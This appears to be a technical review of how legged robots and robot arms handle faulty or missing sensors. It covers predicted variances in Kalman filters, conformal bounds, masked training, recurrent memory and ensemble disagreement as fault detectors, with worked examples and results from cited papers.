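*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose of the predicted variance as capturing aleatoric uncertainty. The variance need not reflect epistemic uncertainty, so a gyroscope bias that looks like a gentle turn will probably get the small variance appropriate to a real one. For more unusual inputs, the variance may rise or fall. Comparing the predictions of several networks can expose part of the epistemic uncertainty.

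The variance can also be too small on familiar inputs, because the network learns it from errors on its training examples, which tend to be smaller than errors on new ones. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested two modified versions of the loss on a problem outside robotics, and both still gave overconfident estimates. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) points out that when the network fits an example almost exactly, it can keep reducing the loss by shrinking the variance towards zero. Practical implementations therefore impose a minimum variance. For a robot, it would make sense to base that minimum on errors measured in new runs rather than on the training data.

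### What a filter does with an overconfident network

The predicted variance matters most when a Kalman filter uses the network's output as a measurement. The gain K determines how far the filter moves towards the measurement:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

In this invented example, a robot moves at 0.50 m/s and the filter correctly estimates this speed, with a variance P of 0.01. A faulty sensor causes the network to output a measurement of 0.80 m/s with a variance R of 0.0025. A variance that matched errors of this size would be 0.09.

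| | With the claimed variance, 0.0025 | With an honest variance, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fused velocity | 0.74 m/s | 0.53 m/s |
| Filter's variance afterwards | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Surprise, in standard deviations | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The surprise is the difference between measurement and estimate, 0.30 m/s, divided by its expected standard deviation, √(P + R). Many filters have a gate that rejects measurements whose surprise is above a chosen limit. A three-sigma gate, which rejects a surprise above 3, lets the faulty value through in both cases. The faulty value does little harm when the filter uses the variance that matches the actual error.

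With the claimed variance, the gate can also reject correct measurements. The filter's estimate is now 0.74 m/s, with a variance of 0.002. If the network reports 0.80 again, the surprise is only 0.9 standard deviations. A correct measurement of 0.50 with variance 0.0025 would have a surprise of 3.6 standard deviations, and the gate would reject it. This calculation omits the uncertainty that the filter adds between measurements, which would reduce the effect.

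The check is weaker still when the network and the filter's prediction share sensors. If both use the same biased gyroscope, they may shift in the same direction, which reduces the difference between them. One way to reduce this problem is to run several filters that each omit a different sensor. Many classical filters also estimate gyroscope and accelerometer biases along with the motion, which a plain velocity network does not, so they can correct a slowly changing bias if the other measurements reveal it.

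### GAIT

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GAIT*, designed a network that can change how much weight it gives each group of sensors. It receives six blocks of numbers, or tokens. One contains the gyroscope's reading, another contains the accelerometer's, and the other four each contain one leg's joint angles, joint velocities and differences from the target angles. An attention mechanism calculates weights for the tokens over seven time steps. A recurrent network then estimates the body's velocity in three directions, with a variance for each.

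Seo and colleagues trained the network on simulated data from one gait, the trot. It learned only velocity for the first 400 of 1,000 iterations, then used the Gaussian loss to learn both velocity and variance. During training, they also hid tokens at random with a probability of 20%, which resembles sensor masking. They added noise to the gyroscope and accelerometer readings, but not to the joint readings, to make the network's errors less dependent on noise that also affects the filter.

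The network was then tested on a real Go1, a four-legged robot, including on three gaits that were not in the network's training data. The table gives velocity errors in m/s. The earlier network is a learned estimator that takes all its readings as one list.

| Gait | GAIT's network | Earlier network | Contact-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.140 |
| Bound (front legs together, then hind legs) | 0.318 | 0.401 | 0.340 |
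| Pace (both legs on one side together) | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.425 |
| Pronk (all four legs together) | 0.363 | 0.566 | 0.422 |

GAIT's network did best on every gait, but its error still roughly tripled outside the trot. The earlier network was slightly better than the contact-based filter on the trot but worse on all three new gaits. If a sensor fault makes a robot change its gait, the change could cause similar errors on top of the fault's direct effect.

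Seo and colleagues also used the network's output as the only correcting measurement in a Kalman filter. This filter's velocity error averaged 0.134 m/s over rubber, slippery, debris-covered and mixed ground, compared with 0.167 m/s for the contact-based filter and 0.152 m/s for the contact-based filter with a method for handling slips.

The predicted variance rose when all four feet left the ground during the pronk, as it should, since the legs then provide little information about the body's speed. The variance can therefore respond to a loss of information from the legs, but no test has checked whether it would also rise for a biased gyroscope.

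### Replacing the variance with a range

In *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics*, Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2026) drop the assumption that the network's errors are Gaussian. They trained a small network on a single 108-second recording of a Vision60, a four-legged robot. The network's errors looked roughly Gaussian on that recording, but not on a new one.

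The filter assumes only that the true velocity lies within a certain distance of the network's estimate with a chosen probability, such as 80%. Conformal prediction sets that distance by taking the network's errors on a separate recording and finding a bound that covers the required share of them. For Vision60, the bounds were 0.2 m/s in the direction of travel and 0.05 m/s in the other two directions. The method assumes that later errors resemble those in the separate recording, so a new sensor fault can make the stated probability wrong.

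At each update, the filter calculates how much probability its current estimate assigns to that range. If the probability is at least 80%, the filter leaves the estimate unchanged. Otherwise, it raises the probability inside the range to 80%, lowers it outside, and approximates the result with a new Gaussian.

In the earlier example, a bound of 0.2 m/s around the faulty report gives a range from 0.60 to 1.00 m/s. The filter initially assigns this range a probability of 16%. After the update, its estimate is 0.62 m/s with a variance of 0.008. The estimate is still wrong, but its larger variance would let a correct measurement of 0.50 m/s pass a gate. Repeated faulty reports would keep shifting the estimate until the filter assigned the wrong range a probability of 80%.

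Simulations by Kulkarni and colleagues show the same trade-off between accuracy and realistic uncertainty estimates. They gave the velocity measurement an error with a constant bias in each run. The ordinary filter's average position error was 2.3 metres, and the new one's was 2.6 to 3.4 metres, depending on the chosen probability. To measure overconfidence, they divided the squared position error by the filter's estimated variance, a ratio that should average about 3 in three dimensions. It was about 100 for the ordinary filter and between 1.9 and 4.0 for the new one. With unbiased Gaussian errors, the ordinary filter was more accurate and its ratio was close to 3.

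On ten recorded routes of Spot, another four-legged robot, the new filter had an average position error of 3.0 metres, compared with 11.5 metres for a filter that used a network's predicted variances. Most of the gap comes from two routes, where the filter using predicted variances had errors of 45.7 and 40.9 metres and the new filter had errors of 6.8 and 2.9 metres. The new filter did better on seven of the ten routes, but one of those seven had supplied the training data and another had supplied the error bounds.

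The network reads only joint angles, velocities and torques, while the filter predicts motion from the gyroscope and accelerometer. A gyroscope fault would therefore not affect the network's estimate at first, and any difference between that estimate and the filter's prediction could help reveal the fault. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this.

### What the tests covered

None of the tests below injected a physical sensor fault and followed it through the estimator.

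| Source | Conditions tested | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Slippery ground, slopes, rough ground | Simulation and real robot |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Failed leg motors | Simulation and real robot |
| Seo and colleagues | Slippery ground, debris, new gaits | Real robot |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Little training data; biased velocity measurements | Recordings of real robots; simulation |
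| Nisticò and colleagues | One outdoor route; a starting orientation wrong by 180 degrees | Recording of a real robot |

The biased velocity measurements most closely resemble a sensor fault. However, Kulkarni and colleagues added the bias to the velocity itself, so the test does not show how a network would respond to a bad encoder.

Recordings have a further limitation, because a wrong estimate cannot change movements the robot has already made. They are still useful for a first test, in which the tester corrupts the raw readings and compares the estimator's actual errors with its predicted variance. A second test must run the policy on the faulty estimate in simulation, to check whether the robot's corrections make those errors grow.

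## Training a policy to work with noisy and missing sensors

Adding random noise to a sensor's readings during training makes a policy depend less on that sensor. It is also the easiest change to make, since the simulator already produces the readings. A one-dimensional example shows the effect of noise and its drawbacks.

### What noise does to the response

Suppose the right command equals a quantity x, such as the speed at which the body is tipping, and x varies around zero with variance s². The policy receives y = x + n, where the noise n is independent of x and has variance σ², and multiplies this reading by a weight w. The average squared error of the command is

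(1 − w)² s² + w² σ²

The first term is the error from responding too weakly, and the second is the noise that reaches the command. The error is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)s² + 2wσ², is zero, which gives

w = s² / (s² + σ²)

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best weight is 0.8. The average squared error is then 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a weight of 1.

The trained policy keeps this weight when the real sensor has less noise than the simulated one. With a perfect reading, a weight of 1 would give the right command, but the policy gives only 80% of it. After a shove, the robot corrects too weakly at first and takes longer to recover.

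Training with noise gives little protection against a constant bias b, which reaches the command as w × b. Halving the bias's effect would require noise with the same variance as the signal, which would also halve the response to real motion. Training noise is usually much weaker. For example, if the gyroscope errors of up to 0.2 rad/s in *LocoWM* are spread evenly over that range and the robot's true rotation rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 rad/s, the best weight w is 0.95, so 95% of a 0.3 rad/s gyroscope bias would reach the command.

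Giving the policy a history of readings can make the problem worse. If the policy averages six readings while x barely changes, the noise variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.04 and the best weight rises from 0.8 to 0.96. Averaging does not reduce the bias, so more of the bias reaches the command. An engineer can prevent this by drawing one random offset per episode during training and adding it to every reading in that episode. Averaging does not reduce this offset either, so if its variance is also 0.25, the best weight stays at 0.8.

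When two sensors measure the same quantity, noise on one makes the policy rely more on the other. If both have a noise variance of 0.25, the best weights are both 0.44. Raising the first sensor's noise variance to 1 changes its weight to 0.17 and the second sensor's to 0.67. This helps if the first sensor often fails, but the policy also uses that sensor less when it is working.

### Hiding sensors and flagging them as missing

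Sensor masking hides a sensor during part of training and usually gives the policy a flag that marks whether the reading is present. With the flag, the policy can learn one response for a healthy sensor and another for a missing one, whereas training with noise forces it to compromise between the two.

The same two sensors each have a noise variance of 0.25. If the first fails and the software substitutes zero, a policy without a flag still multiplies the second reading by 0.44, so it makes less than half of the required correction. A policy with a flag can raise this weight to 0.8 during the outage and return it to 0.44 afterwards. This lowers the average squared error during the outage from 0.36 to 0.20 without changing the response when both sensors work.

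Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, apply masking to walking robots and robot arms. Their Robust Multimodal Encoder (RME) is a network that condenses the observation into a single vector, a list of numbers, for the policy. It works as follows:

1. Small sensors such as joint encoders deliver two to seven numbers each. RME puts all these numbers into one list and adds a flag for each sensor, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. A small network turns the list into a vector.
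2. Each camera has its own image network, which turns the picture into a vector of 512 numbers.
3. RME adds a learned label to each vector to identify its source, and a transformer, a network built on attention, combines them. The transformer accepts any number of vectors in any order, so RME can simply leave out a missing camera.
4. One extra vector is always present and gathers information from the others. The transformer's output for this vector goes to the policy.

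The small sensors share a vector because training was unstable when each had its own. When Peri and colleagues tried separate vectors in a simulated walking task, training succeeded with one of five random seeds for one version of the transformer and with none for two others.

The algorithm chooses which sensors to hide anew for each training batch. With M sensors, it picks a random subset of between 1 and M − 1 of them, then hides each sensor in the subset with probability p, so at least one sensor always remains. If all subset sizes are equally likely, each sensor is missing with probability p/2. With four sensors and p = 0.5, exactly one sensor would be missing 46% of the time, two 21% of the time, and three 4% of the time. An engineer who expects several sensors to fail together, perhaps because they share a cable, should hide them together more often than this.

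### Masking compared with filling in the readings

Imputation replaces a missing reading with a substitute value. Peri and colleagues tested two forms in simulation. One fills in zero, and the other predicts the missing reading with a network that uses the previous ten time steps. They removed one sensor at a time from Walker, a simple two-legged figure, and from a model of Cassie, a two-legged robot.

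With healthy sensors, ordinary Walker policies earned a total reward of 900 to 950. When zeros replaced a sensor's reading, the reward was 5 to 20 times lower for the most harmful sensor failure than for the least harmful one. Learned imputation improved the average reward, and RME improved it more. On Cassie, filling in zeros never produced a usable walk, and learned imputation performed much worse than RME.

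On Cassie, the imputation network's predictions were accurate for the first five to ten steps, then quickly became worse at around 15 to 20 steps. The simulated robot struggled to keep its balance and fell after about 250 steps. Small prediction errors probably changed the robot's movement and took it into states that were rare in the network's training data, where the network's next predictions were worse. A longer history of 50 steps made no significant difference, and a recurrent network only slightly delayed the rise in error.

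This comparison favours RME because the policies that received imputed readings had trained only with complete ones. Peri and colleagues therefore repeated the Walker tests with imputation running throughout training. Both forms of imputation improved but still fell short of RME on average. They did best with the right foot's sensor missing, where they matched or beat RME, probably because Walker hardly depends on that sensor.

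The camera tests used ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with colour and depth images from a first-person and a third-person viewpoint. The baselines differed from those in the other tests. One policy was trained with hidden images, like RME, but learned to reconstruct them. Another used RME's network without masking. The table gives success rates with one of the four image streams missing, averaged over the four possible missing streams.

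| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | RME | Reconstruction | RME's network without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 86% | 72% | 17% |
| Pick up household objects | 83% | 79% | 62% | 18% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 82% | 72% | 15% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 79% | 70% | 19% |
| Open a door | 76% | 77% | 65% | 28% |

Averaged over the five tasks, success was 81% when the policy was trained with masking and 19% when it wasn't, so a network that can accept missing cameras is of little use until it has trained with them missing. In a harder test with only one stream left, RME kept about 70 to 80% of the success rate with healthy sensors, and its average success rate was nearly twice that of the reconstruction method.

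The extra training time varied a lot by task. Training took 20 hours instead of 13 for picking up a cube and 3.1 hours instead of 1 for Walker, but stayed at about 70 hours for Cassie.

### Cassie with missing encoders

Stopping a two-legged robot when a sensor fails can cause the fall that stopping was meant to prevent. When Peri and colleagues cut the motor power of a real Cassie robot after its left shin encoder failed, the robot toppled, whereas it kept walking with the RME policy.

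They then measured how well the robot followed commands with up to four encoders missing, two on the shins and two on the tarsi, the leg segments below the shins. Walking 2.43 metres at the commanded speed should take 9.7 seconds, and turning once on the spot should take 24 seconds. The ordinary policy received zeros in place of the missing readings.

| Missing encoders | Walk, ordinary policy | Walk, RME | Turn, ordinary policy | Turn, RME |
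|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 s | 10.1 s | 25.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Left shin | failed | 9.3 s | failed | 25.2 s |
| Right shin | failed | 9.2 s | failed | 25.4 s |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 s | 7.8 s | 30.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 s | 8.1 s | 32.5 s | 26.9 s |
| Both shins | failed | 8.7 s | failed | 25.4 s |
| All four | failed | 7.7 s | failed | 25.4 s |

The RME policy never fell, which is strong evidence of a difference even though each entry averages only two trials. That is too few to compare walking speeds closely. Without the four encoders, the robot walked at about 0.32 m/s instead of the commanded 0.25 m/s, but the ordinary policy was almost as fast with every sensor working.

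These four encoders sit on joints without motors. Peri and colleagues deliberately kept every sensor that the low-level controller needs, including the encoders on the motorised joints. Masking a motor encoder in the observation would not stop a wrong angle from reaching the PD loop, so the experiment doesn't show that Cassie could walk with a failed knee motor encoder.

### The flags need a detector

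Peri and colleagues assume that the failed sensors are already known. Their flags always showed correctly which readings were missing. On a working robot, a detector would have to set the flags, so it would need to identify which sensor had failed (isolation) as well as detect that a failure had occurred.

If an encoder freezes and its flag stays at 1, the policy receives a false reading marked as healthy. Masked training contains no such examples, so the Cassie results do not show how the robot would react. Masking may still help by reducing the policy's dependence on any one sensor, but this needs a separate test with the flag left at 1.

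A detector can also mark a healthy sensor as missing. This mistake may have little effect on a policy trained with masking, as it would on Cassie, which walked without any of the four encoders. A missed fault could still make the robot fall. Masking therefore makes it reasonable to use a more sensitive detector, which catches more faults but raises more false alarms.

Even a correct flag arrives late. A detector that needs ten readings at 50 Hz leaves the policy acting on bad data for 0.2 seconds. Training could simulate this delay by corrupting the reading for a random number of steps before setting the flag to 0. The policy would then practise recovering from commands it based on bad readings, which it would not learn to do if the flag changed instantly.

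### Choosing which camera to hide

Masking only one of the sensors during training can leave the policy fully dependent on another. Clémente and colleagues compared two ways of hiding cameras while training La-JEPA, their policy for robot arms. One hid only the wrist camera, and the other could hide either the wrist camera or the outside camera, but never both at once. The table gives success rates on two categories of LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered tabletop scenes.

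| Training | Changed viewpoint | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hide only the wrist camera | 11.4% | 42.0% |
| Hide either camera | 43.8% | 67.1% |
| Hide either camera and distort training images | 74.6% | 81.4% |

When only the wrist camera is masked, every training example includes the outside camera's view, so the policy can rely on it completely. But the viewpoint tests move the outside camera. Occasionally hiding that camera during training forces the policy to learn the task from the wrist view as well.

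In these tests, the policy received every image and no signal that any image was distorted, so the improvement is evidence that masking can also help with undetected camera faults. The size of the effect is less certain, because allowing either camera to be hidden also raised the average number of hidden cameras per training example from 0.10 to 0.19, and more frequent masking may account for part of the gain.

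In the final version of the smallest La-JEPA policy, camera masking contributed much less. Clémente and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time and measured how much performance dropped across all of LIBERO-Plus. It dropped by 4.0 points without camera masking, 1.0 without proprioception masking and 13.0 without image distortions. Removing either kind of masking made no significant difference on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, so masking did not measurably reduce performance with healthy sensors.

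Camera masking did not help in every test. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, removing it raised the success rate in randomised scenes by 2.8 points, although Clémente and colleagues consider the difference too small to establish an effect. These scenes add clutter and new textures, and training with fewer cameras does not necessarily make a policy better at handling them.

### Using memory during an outage

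A policy without memory must choose its command from the readings that remain at that moment. A recurrent network can also use what the missing sensor measured before it failed. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at every step:

new hidden state = f(old hidden state, current observation)

If training includes outages, the network can learn to keep an estimate of the missing quantity in its hidden state and to update that estimate using the other sensors and the robot's own actions. Researchers often call this a belief, after the probabilities that an ideal controller would assign to every possible state. A network's belief is usually a vector that may not indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

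The estimate becomes less accurate the longer the outage lasts. Suppose a robot loses the camera that shows its heading and has to calculate it from its rotation rate. If that rate is wrong by a constant 0.3 rad/s, the calculated heading is wrong by 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, after one second and by 34 degrees after two. Walking at 0.5 m/s, the robot would be about 7 centimetres off course after one second and 29 centimetres after two, because the sideways error accumulates as the heading error grows.

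Random errors accumulate more slowly. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 rad/s at 50 Hz would cause a typical heading error of only 2.4 degrees after one second. Errors in estimating a robot's balance can grow faster than either, because a leaning body accelerates as it falls. For a two-legged robot with its weight 0.9 metres above the ankles, an uncorrected error in lean roughly doubles every 0.2 seconds. A policy may therefore be able to rely on memory for several seconds without a heading reference, but only for a fraction of a second without any information about balance.

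*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to legged robots that sense their surroundings. Their sensors can register snow, tall grass and water as solid obstacles, or get no usable measurement from them. Miki and colleagues first trained a teacher policy in simulation with exact terrain information, then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using terrain measurements that could be incomplete, biased or noisy.

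The student's recurrent encoder combines these measurements with proprioception. A learned gate controls how much of the terrain information enters the belief. In simplified form,

belief = g(hidden state) + gate × terrain features

where g is a small network and each gate value lies between 0 and 1. When a gate value is near zero, little of the current terrain measurement gets through and the belief depends mostly on proprioception and memory. The encoder also learns to reconstruct the true terrain from its belief, which encourages it to correct the measurements.

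The network calculates the gate from its own inputs, so it needs no external fault flag. Miki and colleagues also took a four-legged robot with this controller on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for human hikers. The hike shows that the controller can handle natural terrain, but it was not a controlled test of sensor failures. *Learning Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) uses a similar teacher and student for humanoid robots with noisy height maps.

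### Learning to react to invisible obstacles

Imitating a teacher is less suitable when the robot must find out by contact that its map is wrong. A teacher with a perfect map walks around every obstacle, so it never demonstrates how to step back and try another way after bumping into one that the student cannot detect. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, 2023) therefore trained a navigation policy directly by reinforcement learning, with half of the obstacles and pits missing from its map.

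This policy sends velocity commands to an existing walking controller ten times a second. It receives the faulty map along with joint torques, body acceleration and other proprioception, which allow it to detect a collision. The critic receives the true map and the external forces. An extra training term brings the policy's recurrent output closer to the critic's internal representation of the scene.

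In simulation, Jin and colleagues compared it with a classical planner and with an otherwise identical policy whose training map was always correct. The table gives the share of robots that reached the target within 18 seconds.

| Test | Trained with a faulty map | Trained with a correct map | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obstacles visible | 93.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Half visible | 92.0% | 54.0% | 61% |
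| None visible | 84.0% | 33.3% | 53% |
| All pits visible | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Half visible | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77% |
| None visible | 93.0% | 57.3% | 57% |

Training with the faulty map reduced performance only slightly when the map was correct. The two learned policies had similar success rates, and the average time to the target rose from 9.5 to 9.9 seconds around obstacles and from 7.4 to 8.7 seconds around pits. The planner's perfect scores with a correct map are partly due to its larger map, which covered 8 by 8 metres instead of 3 by 3.

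Memory contributed only slightly to these results. When Jin and colleagues replaced the recurrent layer with an ordinary one, robustness fell a little. They argue that the robot can react without remembering much because current readings can reveal a collision. Removing the extra training term, however, hurt performance in every test.

A real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, also found its way around obstacles in a laboratory with no obstacle information, while the planner got stuck. But the policy always avoids places where the map falsely shows an obstacle, which can keep it from reaching the target. It also failed with kinds of map noise it had not been trained on.

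### Short random outages

*MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) tests memory on simulated robot-arm tasks in which the entire observation is replaced with zeros at random steps, with no flag to mark it as missing. The policy gets its input from a recurrent network trained to imitate expert demonstrations and to reconstruct the observation from its belief state.

When only half of the observations arrived, the success rate of MEMBOT's best version fell from 95% to 9% at sliding a plate and from 82% to 7% at pressing a handle. It did not fall on the third test task, closing a drawer, where it was 54% with all observations and 62% with half. The drops on the first two tasks contradict the paper's summary, which claims that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its best performance with half of the observations. Policies without memory managed about 1% on those two tasks and 38% on the drawer, so memory helped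 but did not make the robot reliable.

The losses are surprisingly large given how short the outages were. If each observation has an independent 50% chance of arriving, an outage lasts two steps on average. One reason may be that each task had only 100,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another may be that no flag marks missing observations, so the network has to infer whether a row of zeros is a measurement. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what memory could achieve with better training.

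### A policy that uses only its own past actions

A feedforward policy avoids bad readings by not using sensors at all. In *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (Kobayashi and Yoshizawa, 2021), one policy reads the sensors and another reads only the history of the robot's actions. During training, the robot draws each action from one of the two:

combined policy = w × feedback policy + (1 − w) × feedforward policy

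The weight w is the probability of using the feedback policy. It rises when the feedback policy's proposed actions vary less than the feedforward policy's, and approaches 0.5 when both propose similar actions. Another training term makes the two policies more similar, so the feedforward policy gradually learns from the feedback policy.

Kobayashi and Yoshizawa tested their feedback and feedforward policies on a real snake robot with eight joints. A camera tracked a marker on the robot's head, and in one part of the course they replaced the marker's measured position with a constant, wrong value. The feedback policy drifted sideways and did not recover before the goal, while the feedforward policy continued normally. They analysed one successful case and called it a proof of concept. In simulation, 5 of 30 training runs on a simpler balancing task failed.

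The task suited a feedforward policy because a fixed rhythm generator produced the snake's movement and the policy only adjusted the stiffness of the joints. Like the open-loop oscillators of Raffin and colleagues, such a policy cannot react to a push, and small differences in the starting position accumulate. The fault test also ran the two policies separately, so it doesn't show whether the combined policy would have relied less on the bad sensor. The combined policy's weighting depends on how much the proposed actions vary, and a wrong but steady position reading would not necessarily make the feedback policy's actions vary more.

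### When the remaining sensors are not enough

No training method can recover information that the remaining sensors do not provide. Suppose a robot has lost its cameras and is approaching either a step up, where it should lift a foot, or a pit, where it should stop. If its proprioception is identical in both cases, any policy must respond the same way to both. If the step and the pit are equally likely, the policy can choose correctly at most half the time, however much memory or masked training it has.

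The robot can sometimes gain the missing information by acting. Jin and colleagues' navigation policy could find invisible obstacles by bumping into them, because a collision at walking speed was harmless and produced a clear signal. This strategy would not work at the edge of a cliff. Slowing down can also help, because it gives the robot more time to detect the difference with its remaining sensors before it has to commit to an action.

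Masked training can run into this limit while the robot is still in simulation. Peri and colleagues warn that hiding some combinations of sensors may leave the policy too little information to choose the right action, which can make learning harder. The retraining test used to rank sensors can identify these combinations, and the robot needs another sensor or a safe way to stop in case they fail.

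## Ensembles whose members read the same sensors

A policy trained with masking needs a detector that marks bad readings as missing. One candidate is the deep ensemble, a group of networks that receive the same inputs and learn from the same data but start from different random weights. If a bad reading makes their outputs diverge, the divergence can trigger an alarm.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this method for estimating uncertainty and recommended five networks. Each network outputs an estimate and a variance, and is trained with the Gaussian loss described earlier. All five learn from the full training set, each in a different random order. On a robot, the members could be state estimators, policies, or dynamics models that predict the next observation.

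### Splitting the variance

If member m gives the estimate μ_m with variance σ_m², and μ* is the average of the M estimates, the ensemble's total variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)²

The first term is the average of the members' own variances and mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the variance of the members' estimates. It measures how much the members disagree and is the usual fault signal. Disagreement should rise on unfamiliar readings, because the members' estimates for those readings depend partly on their random starting weights.

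Monitoring the disagreement separately from the total variance helps reveal a corrupted reading. Suppose five estimators, each with a variance of 0.0025, estimate a robot's speed as 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 m/s. Their disagreement is 0.0002. If a corrupted reading spreads the estimates to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m/s, the disagreement rises a hundredfold to 0.02, while the total variance rises only about eightfold.

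The other term, the predicted variance, can also reveal some faults. *PROOF* (2026), a controller for legged robots with a depth camera, uses a variance predicted by a single network. In its examples, strong noise, large artefacts and fully masked images close a gate, which keeps the depth features out of the policy. The predicted variance also rose sharply while the robot was in the air over a gap, so a high value alone does not show that the camera is faulty.

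### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout replaces the ensemble with a single trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Engineers normally disable it afterwards, but here they leave it on, run the network several times on the same observation and treat the outputs as those of an ensemble. This saves training time and memory, although each sample still takes a full run of the network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched or outperformed it in their tests.

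In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a separate network with dropout for each of three sensors on a real one-fifth-scale car. When they made the GPS position jump off the track, the GPS network's total variance rose by orders of magnitude. Grey bars across a camera image only doubled the variance of that camera's network. But both faults made the car crash when the affected network drove alone.

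### A bias that every member shares

Suppose five linear policies calculate a correction by multiplying the gyroscope's yaw rate by 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51. A gyroscope bias of 0.3 rad/s shifts their outputs by 0.144, 0.150, 0.156, 0.147 and 0.153. All five policies are wrong by nearly the same amount. Their average error is 0.15, about 35 times the disagreement between them, which has a standard deviation of about 0.0042.

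Lowering the alarm threshold does not solve this. The spread is about 0.014 times the gyroscope reading, whatever causes that reading, so a real turn at 0.3 rad/s produces the same spread as a 0.3 rad/s bias. If the robot normally turns at up to 1 rad/s, the threshold must allow a spread of 0.014. While the robot walks straight, the alarm would miss any bias below 1 rad/s, including the 0.3 rad/s bias that stopped Ziegler and colleagues' simulated Go2 from walking.

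More members would not help either, because disagreement measures only how the members' errors differ, not the error they all share. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that linear models generally agree even on inputs far outside their training data, whether or not they are right.

### When disagreement rises

Disagreement can expose a small bias if training leaves the members free to use the sensors differently. Suppose each member estimates the yaw rate from two inputs, the gyroscope reading g and a value r calculated from the legs:

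estimate = w_g × g + w_r × r

In healthy training data without noise, g and r are equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes both weights by the same amount, and each member keeps the initial difference between its weights. The five members might end up with gyroscope weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

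A gyroscope bias of 0.3 rad/s again shifts the average estimate by 0.15, but the standard deviation is now 0.042, ten times as large as before. During a healthy turn the members agree exactly, because each member's weights add up to 1. The alarm can therefore distinguish the bias from a turn.

Training with sensor noise can remove this advantage. If both inputs have equal, independent noise, the best weights are equal, and every member learns nearly the same pair. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has the same effect. Both methods can make the estimate more accurate but also make the ensemble less sensitive to a biased sensor.

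Large spikes are easier to detect. In the first example, a spike of 10 rad/s produces a spread of 0.14, ten times the largest spread on healthy readings. Many neural networks become nearly linear far from their training data, with slopes that differ between ensemble members, so the members' outputs move further apart as the spike grows. Members have many more ways to disagree on corrupted images, because noise changes thousands of pixels in combinations that the training images never contained.

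The members of a particular ensemble may not disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so this has to be tested. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that approximate engineering simulations, notes that disagreement is measured without directly comparing the input with the training inputs.

### Tests with corrupted observations

In the most detailed recent test, which used simulated robot arms, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*) trained pairs of SmolVLA policies. Each policy controls an arm from two camera images, a written instruction and the arm's measured state. SmolVLA turns random numbers into actions in ten steps, and the disagreement score compares the two networks at the same intermediate points in this process. Comparing only the finished movements could give false signals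 when a task has several good solutions, because even a single policy may sometimes go left and sometimes right.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted observation has a higher disagreement score than a clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change to the observation | When scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist image black | At the start | 1.00 |
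| Outside camera moved by 4 cm and 6 degrees | At the start | 0.79 |
| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | At the start | 0.62 |
| Mild noise on both images | At the start | 0.59 |
| Heavy noise on both images | During the task | 0.98 |
| Wrist image frozen | During the task | 0.70 |
| Outside camera moved by 2 cm and 3 degrees | During the task | 0.58 |

The pattern fits the linear examples. Black and very noisy images look unlike anything in the training data, whereas a frozen image looks normal and becomes unusual only when it no longer matches the arm's movement. The 3 cm position bias is the clearest weakness. A different score, which compared the arm's state readings directly with those in the training data, separated the biased readings perfectly from clean ones. The bias was therefore detectable from the observations, but the two policies hardly disagreed when given them.

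The poor result for mild noise matters less because that noise caused no observed loss of success, whereas the black wrist image reduced success to zero. Across all the changes Keller and colleagues tested at the start of a task, those that produced a clearer signal also tended to reduce success more. The tests during the task used only two starting states for each of ten tasks, so their figures are less certain.

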